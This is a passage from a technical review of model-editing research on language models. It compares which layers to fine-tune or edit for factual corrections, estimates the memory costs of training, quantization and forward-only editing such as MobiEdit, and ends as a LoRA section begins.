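| Middle only | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| Late only | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.8 |

The choice of layer matters more than the number of layers trained. Compared with training all layers, training only the middle layer more than halves the side effect, but training only the late layer makes it worse.

### The dispute over where facts are stored

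In early work on editing, researchers chose layers by looking for where the model stores a fact. If an MLP is a key-value memory, the obvious approach is to find the MLP that holds the old value and overwrite it. Causal tracing, the restoration experiment behind ROME, pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. Many fine-tuning baselines later used the same layers as ROME and MEMIT.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* challenged this reasoning in 2023. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), the 2023 paper found that a layer's tracing score was often a poor guide to how well an edit at that layer would work. The result held across several versions of the editing problem, and follow-up work found the same in more models.

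This is less puzzling given that every layer of a transformer adds its output to the same hidden state. A late layer can add enough support for "Steve Jobs" to outweigh "Bill Gates", even if a middle layer supplied "Bill Gates". An edit can therefore override the old answer from a different layer than the one tracing identifies as its source.

Tracing can still help choose a layer, but not in every model. Datta and colleagues edited ZsRE facts with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and compared the layer that tracing picked with the average of three random layers. In GPT-2 XL, generalization was 74.7% at the traced layer and 59.2% at the random ones. In Gemma-3-12B, the random layers did better, with 76.9% against 70.4% at the traced layer.

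### A search over 160 locations

ROME computes its weight changes with a formula, so results about where to apply them may not carry over to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues searched for the best place to fine-tune by trying five sets of weights in each layer: the whole layer, all attention weights, the whole MLP, the up-projection and the down-projection. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, which gives 160 locations. They trained each location separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits, breadth-first, and repeated the search in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To save computing time, they measured capability on three tasks (school mathematics, exam questions and translation) instead of their usual five.

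Reliability was close to perfect almost everywhere, in attention weights as well as MLPs. Training the down-projection worked most consistently, while training a whole layer, a whole MLP or all the attention weights occasionally failed at particular layers. This fits the argument about overriding, since gradient descent can write a new answer at almost any depth.

Generalization varied much more. It peaked in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers, rose to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and then fell again. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP gave better generalization than training one projection.

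Capability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher. Single projections did better on capability than larger sets of weights. The search therefore found a trade-off between generalization, which was better with early layers and large sets of weights, and capability, which was better with later layers and single projections.

The interference formula suggests one reason for the early peak in generalization. In an early layer, the input at the word "Microsoft" depends mostly on the word itself, so it should be similar in "Who founded Microsoft?" and "Who established Microsoft?" A change that affects the answer to one question will then affect the answer to the other. By the same reasoning, it should also affect the answer to "Where is Microsoft based?", but the search included no questions of that kind.

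Yang and colleagues gave priority to capability, on the grounds that an editor must not break the model and that more varied training text can improve generalization later. They chose these locations, counting layers from 0:

| Model | Weights to train | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Down-projection of layer 22 | 23rd of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | All of layer 23 | 24th of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Down-projection of layer 6 | 7th of 28 |

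Their general advice is to train the down-projection of a later layer, but only their choice for Llama-3-8B follows it exactly. They report that later layers also worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, though they were not the best. The advice also worked on another dataset and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs.

Locality was not a criterion in the search. Jeong and colleagues measured a locality of only 1.9% for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact when they trained at these same locations, and we can't tell from the search whether another of the 160 locations would have protected neighbouring facts better.

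Repeating the search in a model with 72 billion weights would cost too much, so Yang and colleagues tried two ways of carrying over the Qwen2.5-7B result. One keeps the layer number, so every larger model is trained at layer 6. The other keeps the relative depth. Layer 6 is the 7th of 28 layers, a quarter of the way up, and the 72-billion-weight model has 80 layers:

$$80 \times \tfrac{7}{28} = 20$$

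The 20th layer is layer 19 when counting from 0. Both rules gave high reliability and largely preserved capability. Keeping the same layer number was good enough for the 14-billion-weight model, but keeping the same relative depth worked better at 32 billion. Both rules were tested only within the Qwen2.5 family. The layers chosen for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B differ, so a location that works in one family may not suit another.

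### Choosing a layer from its gradients

A search that takes less compute would help, as long as one layer suits most facts. Datta and colleagues tested whether one does by editing each fact at every layer in turn and noting which layer worked best for it. They then compared these choices with the best single layer for the whole dataset. They call a layer "golden" if using it for every fact does about as well as choosing a layer for each fact separately.

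The experiments used R-ROME on five datasets and three models. On ZsRE, GPT-2 XL reached a reliability of 99.9% with one fixed layer and 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. The gap was usually small but often statistically significant. It was largest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where choosing the layer for each fact raised the score from 82.6% to 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and from 85.4% to 93.0% in Gemma-3-12B. Individual choice has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it takes the best of 48 attempts for each fact in GPT-2 XL.

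A good layer for one dataset was usually good for others. When Datta and colleagues chose a layer on one dataset and tested it on another, reliability fell by only 1.8 percentage points on average. However, the best layer depended on the measure. GPT-2 XL's best layer for reliability was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, while its best layer for locality was always the last, perhaps because an edit there changes little.

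To avoid testing every layer, they propose a score based on gradients. For each question $i$ in a small sample, let $g_{l,i}$ be the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to layer $l$, and $g'_{l,i}$ the gradient of the loss on the new answer. The score is

$$\phi_l = \sum_i g_{l,i}\cdot g'_{l,i}$$

The method discards layers with unusually extreme scores and picks the highest-scoring layer from the rest. It does this without editing the model, and in GPT-2 XL it was about 30 to more than 60 times faster than trying every layer.

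The mathematical case for the score is that a fairly small weight change in a high-scoring layer is enough to lower the new answer's loss. To a first approximation, the smallest change in layer $l$ that lowers this loss by $\delta$ has length $\delta/\lVert g'_l\rVert$. Since $g_l\cdot g'_l$ can't exceed $\lVert g_l\rVert\,\lVert g'_l\rVert$, a high score guarantees that $g'_l$ is fairly long.

This doesn't fully explain why the score works. If only a small change mattered, the length of $g'_l$ alone would be a better guide, because it gives the size of the smallest change exactly. Suppose one layer has gradients $g = (3, 0)$ and $g' = (2, 1)$, and a second has $g = (1, 1)$ and $g' = (3, -3)$. Their scores are 6 and 0, so the method picks the first layer, although the second needs a change only about half as long.

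Datta and colleagues tested the length of $g'_l$ alone on WikiBio. The results were identical to those of the full score in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, but in GPT-2 XL, reliability was 40.6% with the length alone and 74.8% with the full score. The old answer's gradient evidently adds useful information that the argument about small changes leaves out.

The score also has no term for other facts, which appear as $v_l$ in the side-effect ratio. It can therefore favour a layer where edits succeed but do more damage, as the ZsRE results for Gemma-3-12B illustrate:

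| How the layer was chosen | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% |
| Random (average of three) | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Gradient score | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% |

The layer chosen by gradient score was much better for learning the edit than the traced layer, but locality was nearly 17 points lower. In the other two models, locality was about the same with both methods. Across the tests in GPT-2 XL, the gradient score's advantage over tracing on a combined measure averaged only about 2%.

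All these edits used ROME and related methods, and reliability was measured with teacher forcing. The gradient score is easy to compute before fine-tuning, but these experiments don't show that it finds good layers to fine-tune.

### Three layers or all of them

In 2024, Gangadhar and Stratos compared fine-tuning all of GPT-J's layers with fine-tuning only layers 3 to 5, which are three of the six layers that MEMIT edits. They used 10,000 CounterFact edits. The table gives the results for both, with generalization before the slash and locality after it. Reliability was at least 97% in every case.

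| Training data | All layers, with LoRA | Layers 3 to 5, without LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.1% / 34.7% | 61.2% / 47.4% |
| Answer only, with copies | 92.5% / 38.0% | 98.6% / 54.2% |
| Answer only, with copies and unedited facts | 93.6% / 72.0% | 96.8% / 80.2% |

Training three layers instead of all layers improved locality by 8 to 16 points, and the best result came close to the unedited model's 83.5%. But the runs on all layers used LoRA and the runs on three layers didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training fewer layers.

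Another of their experiments helps to separate the effect of dropping LoRA from that of training fewer layers. They trained all layers of GPT-2 XL on the full training set, with and without LoRA. Dropping LoRA raised generalization from 86.5% to 91.2% but left locality almost unchanged, at 74.3% and 74.4%. If GPT-J behaves similarly, most of its improvement in locality came from training fewer layers, while the smaller improvement in generalization may have come from dropping LoRA.

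Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing which layers were updated. Adding unedited facts to the data raised locality by 34 points when all layers were updated and by 26 points when three were. Choosing layers well seems useful alongside such data, though it looks like a poor substitute for it.

These results also seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who tried training several layers together but stopped because it worked poorly and damaged general capabilities. Gangadhar and Stratos didn't measure general capabilities, so they could have missed the same damage in their three-layer model. The unedited facts in their training data might also have prevented some of the damage.

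### Equal-sized bands in a newer model

A fair comparison of layer depths should give each depth the same number of trainable weights. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LSTMem* while designing a memory module for language models. They divided the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B into three bands of eight and added LoRA to one band at a time. Each band had 835,584 trainable weights and the same mixture of attention types.

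The experiment covered 19,086 ZsRE facts, edited in groups of up to 512, with each group starting from the unedited model. Within a group, the model trained on one fact for eight steps, was tested on it immediately, and then went on to the next fact. The loss also included a penalty for getting an unrelated question wrong.

| Layers trained | Reliability | Generalization | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
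| 1–8 | 56.89% | 51.57% | 94.40% |
| 9–16 | 63.15% | 60.06% | 92.70% |
| 17–24 | 64.81% | 63.64% | 74.60% |

Compared with the shallow band, the middle band improved reliability by 6.26 points and generalization by 8.49, and lost only 1.70 points on unrelated facts. The deep band made small further gains over the middle band but scored 18.10 points lower on unrelated facts. Training was also less stable in the deep band, where it diverged in three groups, compared with one in each of the other bands. Shi and colleagues reran the groups that diverged with new random seeds. Including the failed runs instead didn't change the ranking on their combined score, which put the middle band first.

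The scores for unrelated facts are probably too favourable, because the penalty used the same question as each edit's test. This makes the deep band's loss more striking. Each edit was also tested immediately, so the results don't show how well it survived later edits.

The shallow band generalized worst in the band test, whereas Yang and colleagues found that generalization was best in early layers. The shallow band's low reliability explains only part of this difference. Dividing generalization by reliability gives 91% for the shallow band, 95% for the middle and 98% for the deep one, so the shallow band still comes last. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues trained attention weights instead of MLPs, used small adapters, and never returned to earlier edits. Any of these differences could change which depth works best.

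The safest way to choose layers for a particular model is to try several depths on a sample of edits and include questions about neighbouring facts in the test. A published layer number is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on the training method and the measure used to find it.

### One fact and a body of knowledge

Someone who wants to teach a model a whole specialist field has a different problem. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, training one layer beat the untrained model but fell short of ordinary fine-tuning on three collections of legal text:

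- **Housing law:** 1,176 yes-or-no answers about the law in particular US states, each with a citation.
- **Altered statutes:** real legal text with false values in place of the real ones, such as a notice period of 37 days.
- **Corrections:** true values from statutes that the model had previously got wrong.

To choose a setting, the researchers tried six layers and three learning rates on the housing-law data. The down-projection of layer 8 worked best, so they used it for all three collections, with three random seeds each. Ordinary fine-tuning was a strong baseline. On the altered statutes, it raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false value from 13% to 91%.

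The number of facts is unlikely to be the obstacle to using a single layer. Yang and colleagues successfully wrote 100,000 edits into one layer of a larger model, and the housing-law collection has little more than a thousand facts.

The number of trainable weights is a more plausible explanation. Both methods in the legal comparison used LoRA, so the single-layer version trained only a small adapter on one matrix, while ordinary fine-tuning trained adapters throughout the model. On a down-projection the size of Llama-3-8B's, an adapter of the rank used there has about 2.4 million weights, compared with 59 million in the full matrix. The experiment therefore changed both the number of layers and the number of trainable weights. A comparison with equal numbers of trainable weights, like the one in Qwen3.5-2B, might have given a different result.

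The text also differs from that of an edit, which usually has one short answer, and the loss can be computed on that answer alone. In the housing-law data, answers make up only 5% of the tokens that the model learns to produce, and citations make up 81%. In the altered statutes, the values make up 2% of the tokens, and the rest is legal prose. A small adapter in one layer has to fit all of this text, so it may have little capacity left for the answers.

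Results from a different kind of system hint that a body of information benefits from more layers. Shi and colleagues designed a memory module that stores past conversations outside the model's weights. It scored 53.6 on questions about long conversations when attached to all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, and between 48.1 and 50.6 when attached to 12, but here again, more layers also meant more storage.

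Correcting a fact and teaching a subject also differ in whether changes to other answers are desirable. After an edit to Microsoft's founder, any change in the answer about Amazon is an error. But if training on housing law improves an answer about a statute that wasn't in the training text, that is a benefit, and it counts as one in the corrections test. Restricting training to one layer may limit both kinds of change, which makes it more attractive for correcting a fact than for teaching a subject.

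## Where does the memory go, and what reduces it?

Running Llama-3-8B takes about 16 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning takes at least 128 GB, more than any single graphics processor (GPU) in the experiments below can hold. Most of the extra memory stores numbers that the training software keeps for every weight it changes, so freezing most of the weights avoids most of the increase. The remaining memory use depends on the format of the frozen weights and on how much text the software processes at once.

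### Sixteen bytes for each trained weight

To run a model, software normally stores each weight in a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes. Training a weight takes eight times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, gave the usual account of where those bytes go, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. It covers mixed-precision training with Adam, in which the model computes with 16-bit numbers while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy of the weights. Here is the account for Llama-3-8B:

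| Stored numbers | Bytes per weight | Full fine-tuning | One down-projection | Rank-8 LoRA on that matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 2 | 16 GB | 0.12 GB | 0.3 MB |
| Their gradients | 2 | 16 GB | 0.12 GB | 0.3 MB |
| 32-bit copy of the trained weights | 4 | 32 GB | 0.23 GB | 0.6 MB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 64 GB | 0.47 GB | 1.2 MB |
| Frozen weights | 2 | none | 15.9 GB | 16 GB |
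| Total before activations | | 128 GB | 16.8 GB | 16.0 GB |

The down-projection has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or 58.7 million. LoRA represents the change to this matrix as a product of two thin matrices, which together have $8 \times (4{,}096 + 14{,}336) = 147{,}456$ weights at rank 8.

The 32-bit copy uses extra memory to preserve small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. In the 16-bit format that Rajbhandari and colleagues describe, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5005. If Adam adds 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5. After a thousand such steps, the 16-bit weight would still be 0.5, while the 32-bit copy would have reached 0.6.

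Training entirely in 32-bit numbers also takes 16 bytes per weight (4 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for Adam's state), so mixed precision doesn't reduce the memory used for these. It saves memory on activations and on frozen weights, which take 2 bytes each instead of 4.

When an experimenter trains only one matrix, frozen weights take up about 95% of the total memory, so switching from the full matrix to LoRA saves only another 0.8 GB. LoRA saves much more when training covers many layers. Training all 32 down-projections directly adds 26 GB to the frozen model, whereas rank-8 LoRA on the same matrices adds 75 MB.

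Full fine-tuning can also use less memory per GPU without freezing any weights. Plain gradient descent stores no running averages, which would reduce the total to 64 GB, though it may train less well than Adam. The method in *ZeRO* keeps the total at 128 GB but divides it among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds 16 GB, and they exchange about 50% more data than in ordinary parallel training.

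### Activations grow with the amount of text

Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, and it needs intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them takes memory in proportion to the number of tokens processed at once.

Rajbhandari and colleagues give an example for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Its weights take 3 GB, and training it needs 24 GB before activations. For a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, the activations take another 60 GB, or roughly 1.8 MB per token. Scaling this up by the number of layers and the length of the hidden state gives about 3 MB per token for Llama-3-8B. The true figure depends on the design of the layers and on the software, so these are only rough estimates:

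| Text processed at once | Tokens | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| One short edit | 20 | 0.06 GB |
| A batch of 100 short edits | 2,000 | 6 GB |
| A long document | 8,000 | 24 GB |

Activations take up little memory for a single edit because the text is so short, but they take up much more in large batches. In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested MEMIT on batches of up to 1,000 edits but stopped at 100 for FT-L, MEND and SERAC (an editor that keeps new facts in a separate store) because larger batches needed too much memory.

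For fine-tuning, this limit is fairly easy to avoid. The software can process the examples a few at a time, add up their gradients and update the weights once at the end. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as for one large batch, but the software only has to hold a few examples' activations at a time. Breadth-first training with large batches therefore doesn't need much memory, though it may take longer.

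### Why later layers cost less to train

Take again a layer with weights $W$, input $u$ and error signal $d$ at its output. Backpropagation can compute two things from $d$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = d\,u^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = W^{\top} d$$

The gradient on the left is used to update the weights, and computing it requires the stored input $u$. The gradient on the right passes the error signal down to the layer below, and computing it requires only the weights. If $W$ is frozen, the software can skip the left-hand gradient and discard $u$. It still has to keep some activations in frozen layers above the trained one, because passing the signal back through a function such as $\sigma$ requires that function's input.

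Nothing below the lowest trained layer needs a gradient, so backpropagation can stop at that layer, and the software can discard the activations of all lower layers as soon as the forward pass has used them. Yang and colleagues trained layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, counting from 0, so the error signal travels through ten of the model's 32 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B they trained layer 6, so the signal travels through 22 of the 28 layers.

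The same choice also saves time. As a rule of thumb, a layer's forward pass takes one unit of computation and each of the two backward calculations takes another, so full fine-tuning of 32 layers takes 96 units per example. Training one matrix in layer 22 takes 32 units for the forward pass and about ten for the backward pass, less than half as much in total. This is a reason to prefer the later layer when editing either of two layers works equally well, but the memory it saves is small for short edits.

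### Copies of old weights and statistics about other text

Some methods for limiting side effects need extra memory. FT-L needs each weight's original value to clamp it. A copy of these values for one down-projection of Llama-3-8B takes 0.12 GB in 16-bit format. Capping every weight would require a copy of the whole model, which takes another 16 GB. Penalties on changes in the model's predictions, like the ones that use anchor facts, don't need this copy if the experimenter records the original predictions before training.

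Locate-then-edit methods use a formula to calculate the new values of the matrix they change, so they don't need Adam's running averages for that matrix, but they do need statistics about ordinary text. The matrix $C$ in ROME's formula has a row and a column for every entry of the key, so for a down-projection of Llama-3-8B it has $14{,}336^2$ entries, or 206 million. In 32-bit format it takes 0.82 GB, which happens to equal the memory that training the same down-projection with Adam adds to the frozen model. An editor that changes five layers needs five such matrices, though it can keep them on disk and load one at a time. CrispEdit's curvature statistics are about the same size, at 0.9 GB per layer.

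Yao and colleagues report that computing these statistics for ROME and MEMIT can also take hours to days, although they can be reused for all later edits to the same model.

ROME also must run backpropagation. To find the value vector that produces "Steve Jobs", it passes an error signal from the output back to the layer it edits, usually an early or middle one. In theory, ROME and fine-tuning a single down-projection should therefore need almost the same amount of memory. The large savings come from leaving most of the weights unchanged, which both methods do.

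### What researchers have measured

Measured memory use is higher than this account predicts and varies more between methods. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B on an 80 GB GPU. ROME, MEMIT and MEND needed 40 GB or more, and fine-tuning needed about 60 GB.

The 60 GB figure is for a baseline that trained one layer and limited the weight change. Full fine-tuning of this model would take about 108 GB before activations and would not have fit on the GPU. A whole layer of Llama-2-7B has about 202 million weights, so training one should add only 2.8 GB to the frozen model, plus less than 1 GB for a copy of the old values. Most of the 20 GB gap must come from something else, such as the batch size, the number format or the software. For example, software that also computes gradients for frozen weights would waste at least 13 GB.

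In the same experiments, fine-tuning and MEND each took about an hour to make 1,000 edits, while ROME and MEMIT took about six hours.

Yao and colleagues found that most editors used similar amounts of memory. The main exception was MEND, which used more than 60 GB, but only while training its editing networks. That training also took over seven hours on ZsRE. Once trained, MEND made ten CounterFact edits to GPT-J in 0.5 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for FT-L and 143 for MEMIT. MEND's peak memory therefore matters much less to someone using an already trained editor.

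More recent measurements come from Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*. Their method, MetaKE, adjusts the value vector to allow for the constraints on the weight change that follows. They recorded peak memory on one A100 GPU while each editor made a batch of 100 CounterFact edits:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 34.3 GB | 28.9 GB | 9.9 GB |
| MEMIT | 36.8 GB | 31.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
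| MetaKE | 38.0 GB | 35.1 GB | 11.3 GB |
| SPHERE, another locate-then-edit method | 40.9 GB | 35.2 GB | 13.2 GB |

The editing methods differ in memory use by less than 7 GB on Llama-3-8B. Storing that model in 32-bit format takes 32 GB before any editing begins, so the choice of number format could easily affect memory use more than the choice of method.

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) reports lower memory use for MEMIT on single edits, at 25 GB for GPT-J and 4 GB for GPT-2 XL. The smaller batch probably explains part of this, but the software and hardware also differed. For Qwen2-7B, the paper reports 32 GB with MEMIT and 27 GB with GRACE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores replacement hidden states.

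Neither of these comparisons includes fine-tuning, so the figure of 60 GB against 40 GB is the only direct measurement here of fine-tuning against competing methods. It comes from one implementation of one baseline and doesn't establish how much memory fine-tuning a single layer requires.

Training also uses memory in ways that are hard to predict. Rajbhandari and colleagues point out that training software reserves temporary buffers, which can take 6 GB for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Memory can also become fragmented, so that no single free block is large enough for the next request. In extreme cases, they saw training runs fail with more than 30% of the memory still free.

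### Recomputing activations

When activations take up too much memory, activation recomputation, also called checkpointing, can reduce the amount stored. During the forward pass, the software saves the hidden states at only a few layers. When backpropagation reaches the layers between two saved ones, the software recomputes their activations from the lower saved layer, uses them, and discards them.

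In a 64-layer model, for example, the software might save the hidden state at every eighth layer. It then holds eight saved states and the activations of at most eight layers at a time, instead of the activations of all 64. With the best spacing, activation memory grows with about the square root of the number of layers.

Recomputing activations requires a second forward pass. If an ordinary training step takes three units of compute, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, the extra pass raises the total to four, an increase of 33%. In the GPT-2 example, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that recomputation would reduce activation memory from about 60 GB to 8 GB.

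Recomputation would save little memory on a single 20-token edit, whose activations take well under 0.1 GB. It is more useful for training on long documents, or for large batches that would take too long to process in smaller pieces.

### Storing frozen weights in 4 bits

For short edits, the largest remaining use of memory is the 16 GB of frozen weights. Quantization reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced from −0.15 to 0.15, they are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.05.

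At 4 bits per weight, Llama-3-8B takes 4 GB instead of 16 GB. The software also stores scale factors, which set the range of values the 4-bit levels cover. If each group of 64 weights shares one 32-bit factor, the factors add 0.5 GB.

Ordinary gradient descent can't train 4-bit weights, because most steps are too small to reach the next value that 4 bits can represent. QLoRA, a widely used method from 2023, keeps the 4-bit weights frozen and trains LoRA matrices in a more precise format. The software converts each block of weights back to 16 bits when it needs them for a calculation, and the error signal passes through the frozen weights to the LoRA matrices.

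In theory, the same idea works for a single full matrix. Keeping one down-projection of Llama-3-8B in 16-bit format and training it with Adam takes 0.94 GB. With the rest of the model in 4-bit format, the total is about 5.4 GB including scale factors, compared with 128 GB for full fine-tuning. This estimate covers only memory, not whether edits made this way work as well as ordinary ones.

### Can a quantized model keep its edits?

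Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, studied edits to a quantized model that answers questions about British companies. One of their examples is BP, whose chief executive changed in September 2023. They argue that quantization creates a "resolution barrier". If $R$ is the range of the weights and $b$ the number of bits, neighbouring levels are

$$q = \frac{R}{2^b - 1}$$

apart. For a range of 0.3, the gap is 0.02 with 4 bits and about 0.0012 with 8 bits. An edit that moves a 4-bit weight from 0.05 to 0.055 has no effect after rounding. FT-L's usual caps, 0.0005 or less, would rule out every change large enough to survive.

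Their method, CACHE-UK, therefore leaves the quantized weights unchanged and edits a LoRA module. They first trained this module on 12,000 financial documents to adapt OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3.4 billion weights, to finance. LoRA computes $h = W_0x + BAx$, where $W_0$ is frozen. To edit a fact, CACHE-UK makes a ROME-like change to $B$, which has 51,200 entries compared with 10.2 million in $W_0$.

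After each edit, the method tests the model on a set of facts that should stay the same. If the damage to these facts exceeds a threshold, the method adds one to a running total called the debt. Otherwise, it reduces the debt by a half. It then divides the base strength of the next edit by one plus the debt. With a base strength of 0.1 and a debt of zero, one bad result cuts the next edit's strength to 0.05, and two in a row cut it to 0.033.

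Lakra and Feng compared CACHE-UK with their own adaptations of ROME, MEMIT and two other editors on the same 4-bit model. Every method had a reliability of nearly 100%. On rephrased questions, CACHE-UK gave the new answer 28% of the time and the others 12% to 22%. It also did less damage to other facts, with a damage score of about 55% compared with 61% to 66% for the others.

These results don't support the rounding explanation very well. If rounding had erased the edits, the other editors would have failed on the training prompts too, yet they succeeded almost every time. Their edits generalized poorly, but Lakra and Feng can't show that quantization was the cause without testing the same editors at full precision. They also ran each method only once, and they treat gaps of a few percentage points as indicative.

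The LoRA module itself might have contributed to the high damage scores for all the methods, though the experiment didn't test this. The module compresses every input to 16 numbers before multiplying by $B$, so the inputs for different facts have less room to differ. By the interference formula, an edit is more likely to affect other answers when their inputs overlap.

### Estimating gradients without backpropagation

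Another way to save memory is to avoid backpropagation. *MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this to edit Qwen2.5-3B on a phone. It needs only forward passes, so it can discard each layer's activations immediately. It can also use the neural processing unit (NPU) found in many phones, a chip that runs models efficiently but supports training poorly or not at all.

MobiEdit is based on ROME but searches for the value vector $v$ without backpropagation. To estimate the gradient, it adds a small random nudge to $v$, measures the loss, subtracts the same nudge from $v$ and measures the loss again:

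$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L(v+\mu u_i) - L(v-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is a random direction, $\mu$ is the size of the nudge, and $N$ is the number of directions tried. Suppose the true gradient is $(3, 1)$. The loss rises at a rate of 4 along $(1, 1)$, which gives the estimate $4 \cdot (1, 1) = (4, 4)$. It rises at a rate of 2 along $(1, -1)$, which gives $2 \cdot (1, -1) = (2, -2)$. Both estimates are poor, and the second has the wrong sign for one entry, but their average is exactly $(3, 1)$.

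The value vector in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, so a gradient estimate from a few random directions is mostly noise, and the search has to take many small steps. Before further improvements, MobiEdit needed about 20 times as many steps as editing with backpropagation. The noise also helps explain why MobiEdit searches for a single vector and then calculates the change to the matrix with a formula. That matrix, the down-projection, has millions of weights, and a gradient estimate for all of them would be much noisier. Earlier forward-only methods such as MeZO adapted models to whole tasks, but Lu and colleagues note that these methods often needed thousands of steps.

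Two changes recover much of the lost time:

- **Early stopping:** the software checks regularly, for example every 20 steps, whether the model gives the new answer with enough confidence, and stops once it does. This cut the average editing time by more than 40%.
- **Prefix cache:** every step uses the same random opening texts in front of the fact, so the software saves their activations and reuses them. The saved values become slightly out of date as the edit proceeds, and the software refreshes them if the loss stops falling. This saved another 20% to 30%.

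Together they reduced the time to nearly a third. Early stopping may also limit overfitting, for the same reason it helps when fine-tuning on a single fact.

MobiEdit also quantizes most of the model to 8- or 16-bit integers. It keeps the edited vector and the layer just before it in floating-point format, which accounts for only 0.89% of the computing. Lu and colleagues argue that forward-only estimates suit quantized models because backpropagation multiplies rounding errors from layer to layer. If the loss has random error with variance $\sigma^2$, they calculate that the estimated slope has variance

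$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the nudge. They conclude that the noise doesn't grow with the depth of the model. That seems too strong, because $\sigma^2$ itself includes rounding errors from every layer of the forward pass. The formula also shows a practical difficulty. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a nudge of 0.01, the typical error in the slope is about 0.7. A nudge of 0.1 reduces this to 0.07, but a large nudge measures the slope less accurately if the loss curves.

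### From 46 GB to 6.2 GB

Lu and colleagues tested MobiEdit on three phones with 16 or 24 GB of memory. The table compares it with ROME on ZsRE edits:

| | ROME on the phone's main processor | MobiEdit on the NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.14 GB | 6.20 GB |
| Time per edit | 54–76 minutes | 20–32 minutes |

MobiEdit's memory use is impressively low and would fit on an ordinary phone. The reduction by a factor of more than seven is less impressive, because the baseline was unusually wasteful. Lu and colleagues ran the other editors with llm.c, a simple training program that they say lacks memory optimization for the trained part of the model.

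In principle, ROME needs far less than 46 GB. The weights of Qwen2.5-3B take about 12 GB in 32-bit format, and Lu and colleagues put ROME's activations at just over 10 GB. The total is about 22 GB, or half that in 16-bit format. MobiEdit might therefore reduce memory use by a factor of two to four compared with a careful implementation of ROME. MobiEdit also runs on a chip that can't do backpropagation, an advantage that doesn't depend on how ROME is implemented.

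The time comparison has similar problems. MobiEdit ran on a faster chip than the other editors, and the 46 GB those editors need would not have fit in any of the phones. The paper gives ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit the same times to a hundredth of a second, although MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers and ROME changes one. This suggests the figures come from a single measurement or estimate. The energy figures can't be right as printed, since no phone could compute for 20 minutes on a few hundredths of a joule.

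MobiEdit also scored 80.1 on edit success, 13.9 points below MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and 72.6 on locality. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower success to changing only one layer. They also say that MobiEdit does worst on difficult or ambiguous facts, where the target answer gives a weak signal, and that it handles only simple facts in subject–object form. The lower success rate may be acceptable on a phone, for example when a model has to learn the owner's address without sending it to a server. There is much less reason to accept it on a computer with a 24 GB GPU, where quantized weights and ordinary backpropagation through a few layers should fit comfortably.

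## Does LoRA reduce overfitting as well as memory?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory because it trains only two small matrices beside each frozen weight matrix. Experiments only partly support researchers' frequent expectation that such a small update also does less harm to the model's other knowledge. LoRA often preserves general capability better than training a whole matrix, but the model usually learns the edits less thoroughly. There is little evidence that LoRA protects facts closely related to the edited one.

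### How LoRA changes a matrix

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the layer's input from thousands of numbers to $r$, and $B$ expands those $r$ numbers to the length of the output. The number $r$ is called the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. Before training, $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ contains only zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model gives the same answers as the original. After training, software can add the scaled product to $W_0$ and discard $A$ and $B$. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

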